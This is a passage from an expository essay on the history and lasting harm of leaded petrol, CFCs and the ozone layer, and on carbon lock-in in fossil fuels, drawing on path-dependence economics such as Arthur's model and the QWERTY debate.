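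In *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, Nriagu (1998) draws on Loeb to explain why Kehoe's rule suited the companies. They were right to sell leaded petrol if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the damage during the long time it took to prove so.

A committee of medical experts studied the question for the next seven months. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that longer use might cause chronic disease and said research must continue. The Public Health Service took Kehoe's advice and left that research to the industry.

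Kehoe then dominated the subject for about 40 years. The lead industry built his laboratory and paid his salary, apart from one dollar a year from his university, and he was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He argued that people absorb lead naturally, that the body can cope with it, that lead is harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. He put the threshold for children at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood, whereas the current American reference value is 3.5.

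Kehoe's evidence that lead was natural in the human body was poor. For his unexposed group, he first tested workers who did not handle the additive but worked in the same factory as those who did. When critics objected, he tested villagers in Mexico, but their pots and plates contained lead.

It is reasonable to want evidence before banning something useful. Some of the ignorance was also genuine, because few researchers could measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. The rule did so much damage mainly because the companies paying for the research stood to lose if it proved harm. Kehoe's argument outlasted his career. The Oxford Lead Symposium quotes Associated Octel, a maker of the additive, describing lead in 1995 as "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar and salt".

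### Engines, refineries and unnoticed victims

From 1930 to 1976, about 90% of American petrol contained lead. Carmakers built engines that needed high-octane fuel, and refiners relied on lead to supply it, so neither could easily change alone. This is an example of technical interrelatedness, which Puffert lists among the causes of path dependence.

This dependence was weaker than the industry claimed. In the early 1970s oil companies warned that removing lead could close as many as 50 refineries. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall that only one refinery closed, a small, old one that may have closed for other reasons. They had drafted the regulation, so they are not neutral, but many closures would have been hard to miss.

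Most people harmed by leaded petrol didn't know it, and no parent could trace a child's poor marks to exhaust fumes. In ACAMH's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health*, Aaron Reuben, who studies the effects of lead, compares the typical case to a low-grade fever. People would not have gone to hospital but would have found life slightly harder.

The harm was also hard to see because almost everybody had been exposed. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8% of young American children surveyed from 1976 to 1980 had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. To study the effect of low levels, scientists needed children who had them, and Bridbord and Hanson point out that there were hardly any until the phase-out had begun.

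### Clair Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. To keep it out, he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. He then used his methods to measure lead in Greenland ice, deep-water tuna and ancient mummies. Needleman reports that, by these measurements, modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as people who lived before metalworking.

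Kehoe had called the lead in people's bodies "normal". Patterson replied that the amount was typical but far above the natural level. Kehoe's laboratory had missed this because its own air and chemicals contained lead.

Patterson published his argument in 1965. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called him "woefully ignorant" but recommended publication so that other scientists could demolish it. The next year both testified to a Senate committee. Kehoe said he had more experience in the field than anyone else alive. Patterson said lead harms people by degrees, with no sharp line between poisoned and healthy. He lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute because of his views. The losses followed a meeting at which, by his account, people from the Ethyl Corporation tried to buy his support.

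Patterson had shown that modern lead levels were unnatural, but not how much harm they did. Bridbord and Hanson therefore based their regulation on other evidence, such as studies of lead in roadside dust and in children's blood. They also worried that if they relied on Patterson's work and the industry discredited it in court, the judges might strike down the whole regulation.

### How the United States stopped

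Efforts to cut other kinds of pollution helped end leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in emissions of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel from new cars. Carmakers planned to do this with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases as they pass over platinum, but lead ruins the platinum. GM had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, and it now needed petrol without lead.

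Converters alone would have phased out leaded petrol only as fast as old cars wore out, so in December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered refiners to reduce lead on health grounds. The Ethyl Corporation sued, and a three-judge panel struck down the order. In March 1976 the full court restored it. The court ruled that the law was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm, which reversed the Kehoe rule after half a century.

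The average gallon of American petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The limit was 0.1 grams by 1986, and lead was banned completely in petrol for road vehicles in 1996. During the debate, the industry warned that refiners might replace lead with chemicals that cause cancer. That was a fair concern, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* still advises against using benzene or manganese as replacements.

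### Why poorer countries stopped later

In 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries were still using it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021) reports that local oil dealers and lead producers resisted the change, and that refineries needed new investment. Many countries also did not require catalytic converters, so their carmakers and drivers had less need for unleaded petrol.

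Lack of money and attention seems to explain the delay better than deep dependence on lead. In 1996 the World Bank estimated that health care savings would be more than ten times the cost of switching. Twenty-five African countries agreed in 2001 to phase out leaded petrol, and all of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using it by 2006. According to Africanews (2021), the slowest countries included North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan, which had stopped by 2016, and Yemen, Iraq and Algeria, which stopped later. War or isolation probably slowed several of them.

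UNEP cites an estimate that banning leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. It also lists lower crime among the benefits, but that effect is much less certain.

### The harm that ended with use

Blood lead fell quickly when leaded petrol disappeared. The average for American children under six was 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s and 3.6 by 1996. Lead in food and paint was also falling, so the end of leaded petrol does not account for the whole change.

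Shanghai began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, and the share of children with blood lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre fell from 57.8% to 25.7% in a single year, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. By 2006 it was 5.8%. Because the first drop was so fast, most of these children's exposure must have come from lead that people were still adding to the environment, not from lead already in the ground.

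### The loss of IQ

People who grew up breathing the lead did not recover when it went away, because it had affected their brains as they developed. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated the effect on the IQ of everyone living in the United States in 2015. They worked in four steps:

1. They took blood tests of 11,616 children aged one to five from national surveys between 1976 and 2016.
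2. No national blood tests existed for 1940 to 1975, so they estimated blood lead in those years from the amount of leaded petrol Americans used.
3. They used population records to work out how many people alive in 2015 had grown up with each level of lead.
4. They multiplied the size of each group by the IQ loss that an earlier international study had linked to that level.

The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, 5.9 points on average. By 2030 the total should fall to 709 million, as the most exposed generations die and children with little exposure replace them.

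An individual would hardly notice losing 2.6 IQ points, but the loss matters more across a population. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability. If everyone lost 2.6 points, that share would rise to about 3.4%, an increase of nearly half.

The 824 million points include the effects of lead from paint and pipes as well as petrol, because the blood tests measured lead from every source. Petrol was the largest source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The figures for people born before the mid-1970s rest on the assumption that petrol and blood lead were related in the same way before 1976 as afterwards.

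The link between blood lead and IQ is more contentious. Ernhart, a former member of the international study's team, objected that three of the study's four measures of exposure showed no significant link with IQ at the lowest levels. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that they had decided in advance to focus on whichever measure had the strongest link. Deciding in advance is good practice, but choosing the strongest of several associations tends to exaggerate the effect.

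Poverty may also explain some of the association, since poor children tend to have both more lead in their blood and other disadvantages. *The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* acknowledges this weakness in much of the research. It also describes newer studies that avoid much of the problem by using differences in exposure created by programmes that inspect homes for lead paint. These studies still find that lead harms children's development. Leaded petrol therefore very likely lowered IQ, but the total loss could be well above or below 824 million points.

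### Mental illness, memory and crime

The same three researchers later used a similar method for mental health. *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population* (McFarland, Reuben and Hauer, 2025) estimated that leaded petrol had caused 151 million extra mental disorders by 2015. One person can have several disorders, so this does not mean 151 million people. The average American's general tendency to mental illness rose by 0.13 standard deviations, or about two points on an IQ-style scale.

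The estimate assumes that lead causes mental illness, not just that the two are associated. Popular Science's *Childhood leaded gasoline exposure damaged Americans' mental health* points out that it also assumes the results of small studies apply to the whole country. One such study, *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits*, followed 579 New Zealanders who had blood tests at age 11. Each extra 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood was associated with a score 1.49 points worse on a scale of mental illness at age 38. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.22 to 2.77, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large.

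*Blood Lead Concentrations and Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms in Childhood*, another small study, found that children with more lead in their blood later had more symptoms of depression, but not more anxiety. The evidence on mental illness is weaker than the evidence on IQ, and the evidence on old age is weaker still, although a conference abstract cited in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* links high lead in the air between 1960 and 1974 to memory problems half a century later.

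The most disputed claim is that lead exposure increased violent crime. American violent crime rose and then fell about two decades after lead in petrol did, when exposed children had reached the age at which people commit most violent crime. Mother Jones' *Lead and Crime* presents the argument of Rick Nevin, a researcher who thinks the match is too close to be a coincidence, especially since lead in paint and murder rates showed a similar pattern earlier in the century.

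Lead could plausibly increase crime by making people more impulsive. But many trends rose and fell once in the late twentieth century, and a researcher who can choose the delay between two of them will often find a good match. MDedge reports that lead had a weaker link with criminal offending than with mental illness in the New Zealand study. Leaded petrol may have contributed to the crime wave, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

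### Lead in soil and aviation fuel

Lead from exhausts settled on the ground, most heavily near busy roads. In the early 1970s researchers found thousands of parts per million of lead in urban dirt and dust, and the levels depended on distance from the road. This pattern pointed to petrol, since lead from old paint would collect around buildings. Young children swallow the dust when they put their hands in their mouths, and dry soil can blow back into the air.

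In 1980 Patterson predicted that lead would probably be found to have made older American cities "more or less uninhabitable". Mielke (2016) takes up this warning in *Lead Risk Assessment and Health Effects*. Children's blood lead has since fallen enormously in those cities, so the old lead does far less harm than fresh exhaust did. It can still be dangerous in particular neighbourhoods, and it will stay there until someone removes or covers the soil.

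Small exposures to lead still matter because each added microgram seems to do more damage when blood lead is low. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study in which children's IQ fell by 7.4 points as blood lead rose from 0 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by only 2.5 more points between 10 and 30.

Many piston-engine light aircraft still burn leaded fuel, which the 1996 US ban did not cover. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry set a target of phasing it out by the end of 2030. Other sources of lead now affect far more people. UNICEF estimates that 800 million children have high levels of lead in their blood, largely because of poorly regulated industries such as battery recycling.

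## CFCs: a global harm that was stopped

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that contain chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Thomas Midgley, who had earlier put lead into petrol, developed them with two colleagues in 1928 as a coolant for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs, and almost all production for ordinary uses has ended. The ozone layer is recovering, but full recovery will take decades more.

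### A safe refrigerant

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could kill people in their sleep. Midgley's team wanted a coolant that would neither burn nor poison anyone. In 1930 he demonstrated one to the American Chemical Society by breathing in the gas and blowing out a candle with it. General Motors and the chemical company DuPont sold it as Freon.

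CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. Nobody warned against them as doctors had warned against leaded petrol. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found traces of one CFC all over the Atlantic, and he wrote in 1973 that it posed no conceivable hazard. CFCs therefore fit the first half of the Collingridge dilemma well, since people did not know about the harm while the technology was spreading.

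### How chlorine destroys ozone

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered what eventually happened to these gases. Their 1974 paper in *Nature* set out the following steps:

1. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain, so over several years air currents carry them up to the stratosphere.
2. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split them, which releases a chlorine atom: CFCl₃ + light → CFCl₂ + Cl
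3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Steps 3 and 4 together turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is unchanged and can repeat the reactions. A single chlorine atom can destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a more stable compound and leaves the stratosphere.

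Molina and Rowland also estimated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years and that concentrations would reach 10 to 30 times their 1974 level if emissions continued, so most of the damage was still to come.

### From hypothesis to treaty

The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, when the evidence was still theoretical. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans because pumps and other propellants already existed. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were dangerous, much as Robert Kehoe had promised for lead in 1925.

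The case for going further then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 a better understanding of the chemistry had lowered its estimate to 2–4%.

In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone above their station each October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". The 1974 theory implied gradual losses around 40 kilometres up, but the hole was much lower and appeared within weeks every southern spring.

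Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in compounds that don't destroy ozone. In the Antarctic winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air so cold that clouds form even in the very dry stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert the chlorine into a form that sunlight can split, so ozone destruction begins when the sun returns in spring. The American chemist Susan Solomon helped work this out, and in 1986 she and other researchers travelled to Antarctica, where they linked the damage to CFCs, as enikos.gr's *Η «επούλωση» της τρύπας του όζοντος κρύβει μία παγίδα* recounts.

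Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while aircraft were still collecting the measurements that settled the question. Under the Kehoe rule, they would have waited for the results. The protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, whereas about half a century passed between the first warnings about leaded petrol and the first serious limits on it in the United States.

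The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have stopped chlorine from building up. But these modest early cuts gave governments the confidence to accept larger ones. They agreed on a complete phase-out in 1990, and in 1992 they moved rich countries' deadline up to 1996. Poorer countries had until 2010. Mostafa Tolba, the UN official who helped negotiate the treaty, called the treaty a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*.

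### Why countries joined

The economist Scott Barrett analysed the treaty's incentives in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He drew on a US government study from the time of the negotiations, which estimated what the original treaty would be worth to the United States. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| All parties cut CFCs | 3,575 | 21 |
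| Only the US cuts CFCs | 1,373 | 21 |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century, so the total depends on how one values those lives. But cutting CFC use unilaterally would have been worth the cost even if the study had overstated the benefit sixtyfold. The largest user of CFCs therefore had a strong reason to act whatever other countries did, unlike in most environmental negotiations, where each country would prefer the others to bear the cost.

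It still wanted a treaty, because cuts by other countries would more than double its benefit. Production could also have moved abroad, so the treaty restricted trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that did not join. Barrett considers this threat central to the treaty's success. A country that refused to join could lose both its supply of CFCs and its export market for refrigerators. The penalty grew as more countries joined, and eventually every country did.

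Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol. China and India expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator, and both stayed out until rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching from CFCs through a Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

CFC makers were also easier to persuade than oil companies or carmakers would have been. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs. DuPont, the largest, produced about a quarter of them, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It was also well placed to sell the replacements, which cost more and would find few buyers while CFCs were legal. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and in 1988 it said it would stop making CFCs.

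The availability of substitutes only partly explains the treaty's success, since several of the main ones were not in commercial production in 1987. A binding timetable gave companies a reason to develop them. Some users, such as electronics firms that switched to cleaning circuit boards with water, found they needed no substitute gas.

Some economists think self-interest explains even more than Barrett allows. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries would have made most of the early cuts without a treaty, so the agreement may have been mostly symbolic at first. Their argument is plausible for rich countries in the late 1980s, but much less so for poorer countries, which began their phase-out after the fund and the trade restrictions were in place.

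### Modelling a world without the treaty

In 2009, Paul Newman, a NASA atmospheric scientist, and his colleagues published the best-known simulation of a world without controls on ozone-depleting gases. They assumed that production would have grown by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years. In their model, the world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Holes appeared over the Arctic as well as the Antarctic, and ozone over the tropics collapsed in the 2050s. By 2065, the summer sun in a city such as Washington would burn fair skin in about five minutes.

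CFCs are also strong greenhouse gases. Paul Young and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2021 that uncontrolled CFCs would have added about 2.5°C of warming by 2100. About 1.7°C would have come from the gases themselves, and 0.8°C from ultraviolet damage to plants, which would have taken up less carbon dioxide. The research organisation IISD cites a lower figure of up to 1°C, but that is for 2050.

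These models show how much damage CFCs could have done, not how much the treaty prevented. They assume that companies would have kept expanding production while two thirds of the ozone layer disappeared and people got sunburned within minutes. Barrett's figures suggest that the United States would have acted alone long before then. Without the treaty, a later phase-out that varied between countries is more realistic. In the significance, persistence and contingency framework, the harm was potentially enormous, but the treaty's contribution was perhaps to end it a decade or two sooner and in every country. Even that would be a large benefit, because each extra year of emissions would have affected the atmosphere for decades.

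### Why recovery takes so long

CFCs break down only in the stratosphere, and it takes a long time for the whole atmosphere to circulate through it. The average lifetime of a molecule is about 52 years for CFC-11, which manufacturers used mainly in foam, and about 100 years for CFC-12, the main refrigerant. If emissions stop completely, the share of a gas with lifetime τ that remains after t years is:

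e^(−t/τ)

After 50 years, 38% of the CFC-11 and 61% of the CFC-12 would still be in the air. After a century, 15% and 37% would remain. Some emissions also continue, because old refrigerators and the foam in buildings still leak.

Ozone-depleting gases in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000, and they have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency.)

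Every four years, WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a scientific assessment. The 2022 edition expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world. In November 2026 ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gave the 2070s for the Antarctic hole. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). (NOAA is the US government's agency for the oceans and atmosphere.)

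The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, which widened the area cold enough for the clouds to form. At its largest, the 2026 hole covered 27.1 million square kilometres. Newman estimates that it would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger in the same weather if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

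### The illegal CFC-11

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that somebody seemed to be making CFC-11 again. Its concentration in the atmosphere was still falling, but since 2012 only about half as fast as before. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. Leaks from old foam could not easily explain the increase, and countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

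They then narrowed down the source. The gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which suggested that the source was in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 arrived together with other pollutants from East Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted foam companies in China, and 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheap.

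In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used hourly measurements of CFC-11 from stations in South Korea and Japan, and modelled where the wind had come from before each rise. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the global increase, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest, because many parts of the world are too far from any station.

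The Chinese government closed factories and tightened inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their pre-2013 level. The episode probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The treaty's reporting system missed the violation because it relies on what governments declare. Scientists found it because CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, where anyone with a good enough instrument can measure them. This monitoring has to be maintained, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

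### A legal loophole

Factories are still allowed to use ozone-depleting gases as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals such as plastics and newer refrigerants. Negotiators exempted this use because they assumed that only 0.5% of the gas would escape and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found both assumptions wrong. Feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if feedstock use had stayed at its 2000 level and only 0.5% of the gas escaped.

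Reimann and colleagues calculate that these leaks could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11, until about 2073. Without the delay, their recovery date would be about 2066. That is much later than the official date of 2040 for most of the world, presumably because they measure recovery differently, so the length of the delay is more informative than the date. Countries discussed feedstocks at their meeting in November 2025 but could not agree, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

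### Substitutes that warm the climate

The first substitutes for CFCs were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. Countries are now phasing them out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which came next, contain no chlorine and do not damage ozone. But they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the HFC most common in car air conditioners warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

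In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to cover HFCs and commits them to cutting HFC use by about 80% by 2047. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that full compliance could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. At least 164 parties have ratified the amendment, according to Carbon News.

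Two problems could weaken the amendment. First, the HFC-23 emissions that countries report do not match atmospheric measurements. HFC-23 is a by-product of making another refrigerant and the most potent greenhouse gas among the HFCs. Second, funding has fallen. The Multilateral Fund received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, and EIA estimated that it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the following three years. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28% less than before, while demand for cooling is growing quickly in poorer countries.

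### Which conditions are rare

The Montreal Protocol worked partly because of its design, which negotiators of other treaties can copy. They can begin with small cuts, give poorer countries more time and money, ask scientists to review the evidence regularly, and restrict trade with countries that don't join.

The economics of the CFC phase-out are much harder to reproduce. CFCs were a minor product for the companies that made them, and most users could replace them without changing how they lived. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and a country that cuts its emissions alone pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the benefit. Nuclear disarmament is also different, because a government may believe that giving up its weapons would put it in more danger if others kept theirs.

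The victims also had unusual political influence. Skin cancer from a thinner ozone layer threatened fair-skinned people most, and many of them were voters in the rich countries that used most of the CFCs. Leaded petrol harmed children in those same countries, yet governments took far longer to act on it. Part of the reason may be that companies with a stake in lead controlled most studies of it for 40 years, while university and government scientists studied the ozone layer from the start.

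Timing also helped, because the hole appeared while CFCs were still cheap to replace and most of the possible damage lay ahead. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, so if manufacturers had used bromine instead, a severe hole could have opened in every season by the 1970s, before anyone knew how to explain it.

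## Fossil fuels: dependence on a harmful energy system

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. With these engines, people could burn coal to do work that had needed muscle, wind or falling water. Oil and gas engines and power stations followed. Fossil fuels still supplied about 80% of the world's energy when *Carbon Lock-In* (Seto, Davis and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research on why they are hard to give up. The carbon dioxide (CO2) that fossil fuels release is the main cause of climate change.

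### Large benefits and a late harm

The average person's income has risen more than tenfold since 1820, and life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to over 70 today. Fossil fuels are one cause of these gains, along with vaccines, clean water and better government. No country has industrialised without cheap, reliable energy, and for more than a century most of that energy has come from fossil fuels. They have probably done more good than any other harmful technology covered so far.

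Some of the harm was obvious early on, such as deaths in mines and smoke over cities, but the warming was not. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the CO2 in the air would heat the Earth by several degrees, but he expected the warming to be slow and pleasant. The UN's climate panel did not conclude until 1995 that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. By then, whole economies depended on coal, oil and gas, so the case fits both halves of the Collingridge dilemma.

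### How luck can decide between technologies

In W. Brian Arthur's model, a technology can win a market by chance because small early leads grow. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined people arriving one at a time to replace worn-out equipment with one of two new technologies, A or B. The value of each technology to a buyer is a personal preference plus a return that grows with the number of people who have already chosen it, for example because manufacturers learn from experience. Half the buyers (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B.

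Here is an example with invented numbers, where a and b are the numbers of earlier buyers of A and B:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + a | 6 + b |
| Type S | 6 + a | 10 + b |

At first, all buyers follow their own preference. But once A is five buyers ahead, even a type S buyer does better with A, because 6 + a is more than 10 + b. Every later buyer then chooses A, which widens its lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets five ahead.

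If the two types arrive in random order, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer until it reaches five in either direction. On average, this takes 25 buyers. If A is ahead by x, its chance of winning is (x + 5)/10. So A starts with a 50% chance, and if the first two buyers are type R, its chance rises to 70%. The technologies are equally good and equally popular, so only the order of arrival decides the winner.

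The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, A is worth 10 + a, and B is worth 8 + 2b, where a and b are the numbers of earlier buyers of each. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. The eleventh buyer gets 20 from A but would have got 28 from B if the first ten had chosen it. A subsidy of just over 2 would have persuaded the first buyer to choose B, but the eleventh would need more than 12. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, describes the result as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies".

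These results hold only if returns keep growing. If returns level off, both technologies can survive. Arthur expected most ways of generating electricity to share the market, because their costs eventually rise with use. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive once engineers have dammed the best rivers. The model therefore does not show that coal was bound to shut out its rivals.

Arthur's own example of luck was the car. In the 1890s steam, electric and petrol cars competed, and petrol took a small lead late in the decade that its rivals never overcame. Unruh adds that in 1885 petrol had seemed the least promising of the three. Two accidents helped it. An 1895 race led the carmaker Ransom Olds to switch to petrol, and the horse troughs where steam cars took on water were closed. Petrol's win may not have mattered much for the climate, though, because steam cars also burned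 fuel and electric cars would have run largely on coal power.

### The QWERTY keyboard and its critics

The most famous example of this kind of theory is David's account of the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes developed the layout in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the metal type bars in his typewriter from jamming. Later machines did not have this problem, and some had more sensible layouts. By David's estimate, there were no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. But touch typing arrived late in that decade, and people first learned it on QWERTY machines. Retraining typists cost much more than changing the keys on new machines, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.

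August Dvorak patented a rival keyboard layout in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments in which the faster typing paid for a typist's retraining within ten days. If that is right, employers have lost money for decades by not retraining their typists.

In Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), Liebowitz and Margolis recount finding a copy of the Navy study in a Vermont farmhouse attic. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while 18 given more training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid much of that group's early improvement. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was also the Navy's leading expert on this kind of study, and by one account he ran the experiment himself.

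The QWERTY case is therefore much weaker than its fame suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis think the same is true of most such cases, and distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people regret the choice later but could not have known better. In the third, people could have recognised and achieved a better option but did not, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that examples of this kind are very hard to establish.

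By this standard, burning coal in 1800 was at worst a mistake of the second degree. Building a coal power station today is a better candidate for the third, because we now know that burning coal warms the climate. But, as with leaded petrol, most of the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, and it can make a harm persist even without increasing returns.

### Carbon lock-in

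Unruh argues that increasing returns do play a part, and that governments and companies strengthen them. His term "carbon lock-in" describes a system in which fossil fuel technologies and the institutions around them support each other. Electricity is one of his main examples. In the 1880s Thomas Edison's direct current could travel less than two kilometres, so it needed many small local generators. Alternating current could travel much further, and after it became the standard, companies built large power stations near coal supplies. Regional or national monopolies ran the new grids. A similar system of roads, service stations and public agencies grew up around cars. In the United States, petrol taxes help pay for highways, which encourage people to drive more and buy more petrol.

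Seto and colleagues, who include Unruh, divide carbon lock-in into three types:

- Infrastructure and technology: power stations, pipelines and refineries last for decades, and a pipeline built for oil is worth little without it.
- Institutions: the owners of such assets have a reason to lobby for rules that protect them.
- Behaviour: people get used to driving and to large, warm houses, and the layout of a city can leave them little choice.

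Weakening one type can increase resistance in the others. The whole arrangement can be bad for society but work well for the people who profit from it.

Unruh supports his account with evidence that people ignore profitable ways to save energy. A British government study in 1980 found that the country could cost-effectively cut the energy it used per unit of output by 20%. After it had done so, another study in 1990 found that it could cut a further 20%. Many economists doubt such findings, for much the same reason that Liebowitz and Margolis doubt the keyboard story. These economists argue that if saving energy were so profitable, more people would do it, so the engineers' estimates probably leave out some of the costs.

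A simpler obstacle is that existing equipment has already been paid for. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, $40 for construction and $30 for fuel and upkeep. Solar power at $50 would be cheaper than building a new coal plant but more expensive than running an old one. Coal power emits roughly a tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so in this example a carbon tax of more than $20 a tonne would make it worth closing the old plant. Seto and colleagues cite an assessment that it would take a tax of up to $100 a tonne to make replacing some coal plants worthwhile, and more than $1,000 for petrol cars. The figure for cars is probably out of date, because batteries have become much cheaper.

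### Emissions from equipment that already exists

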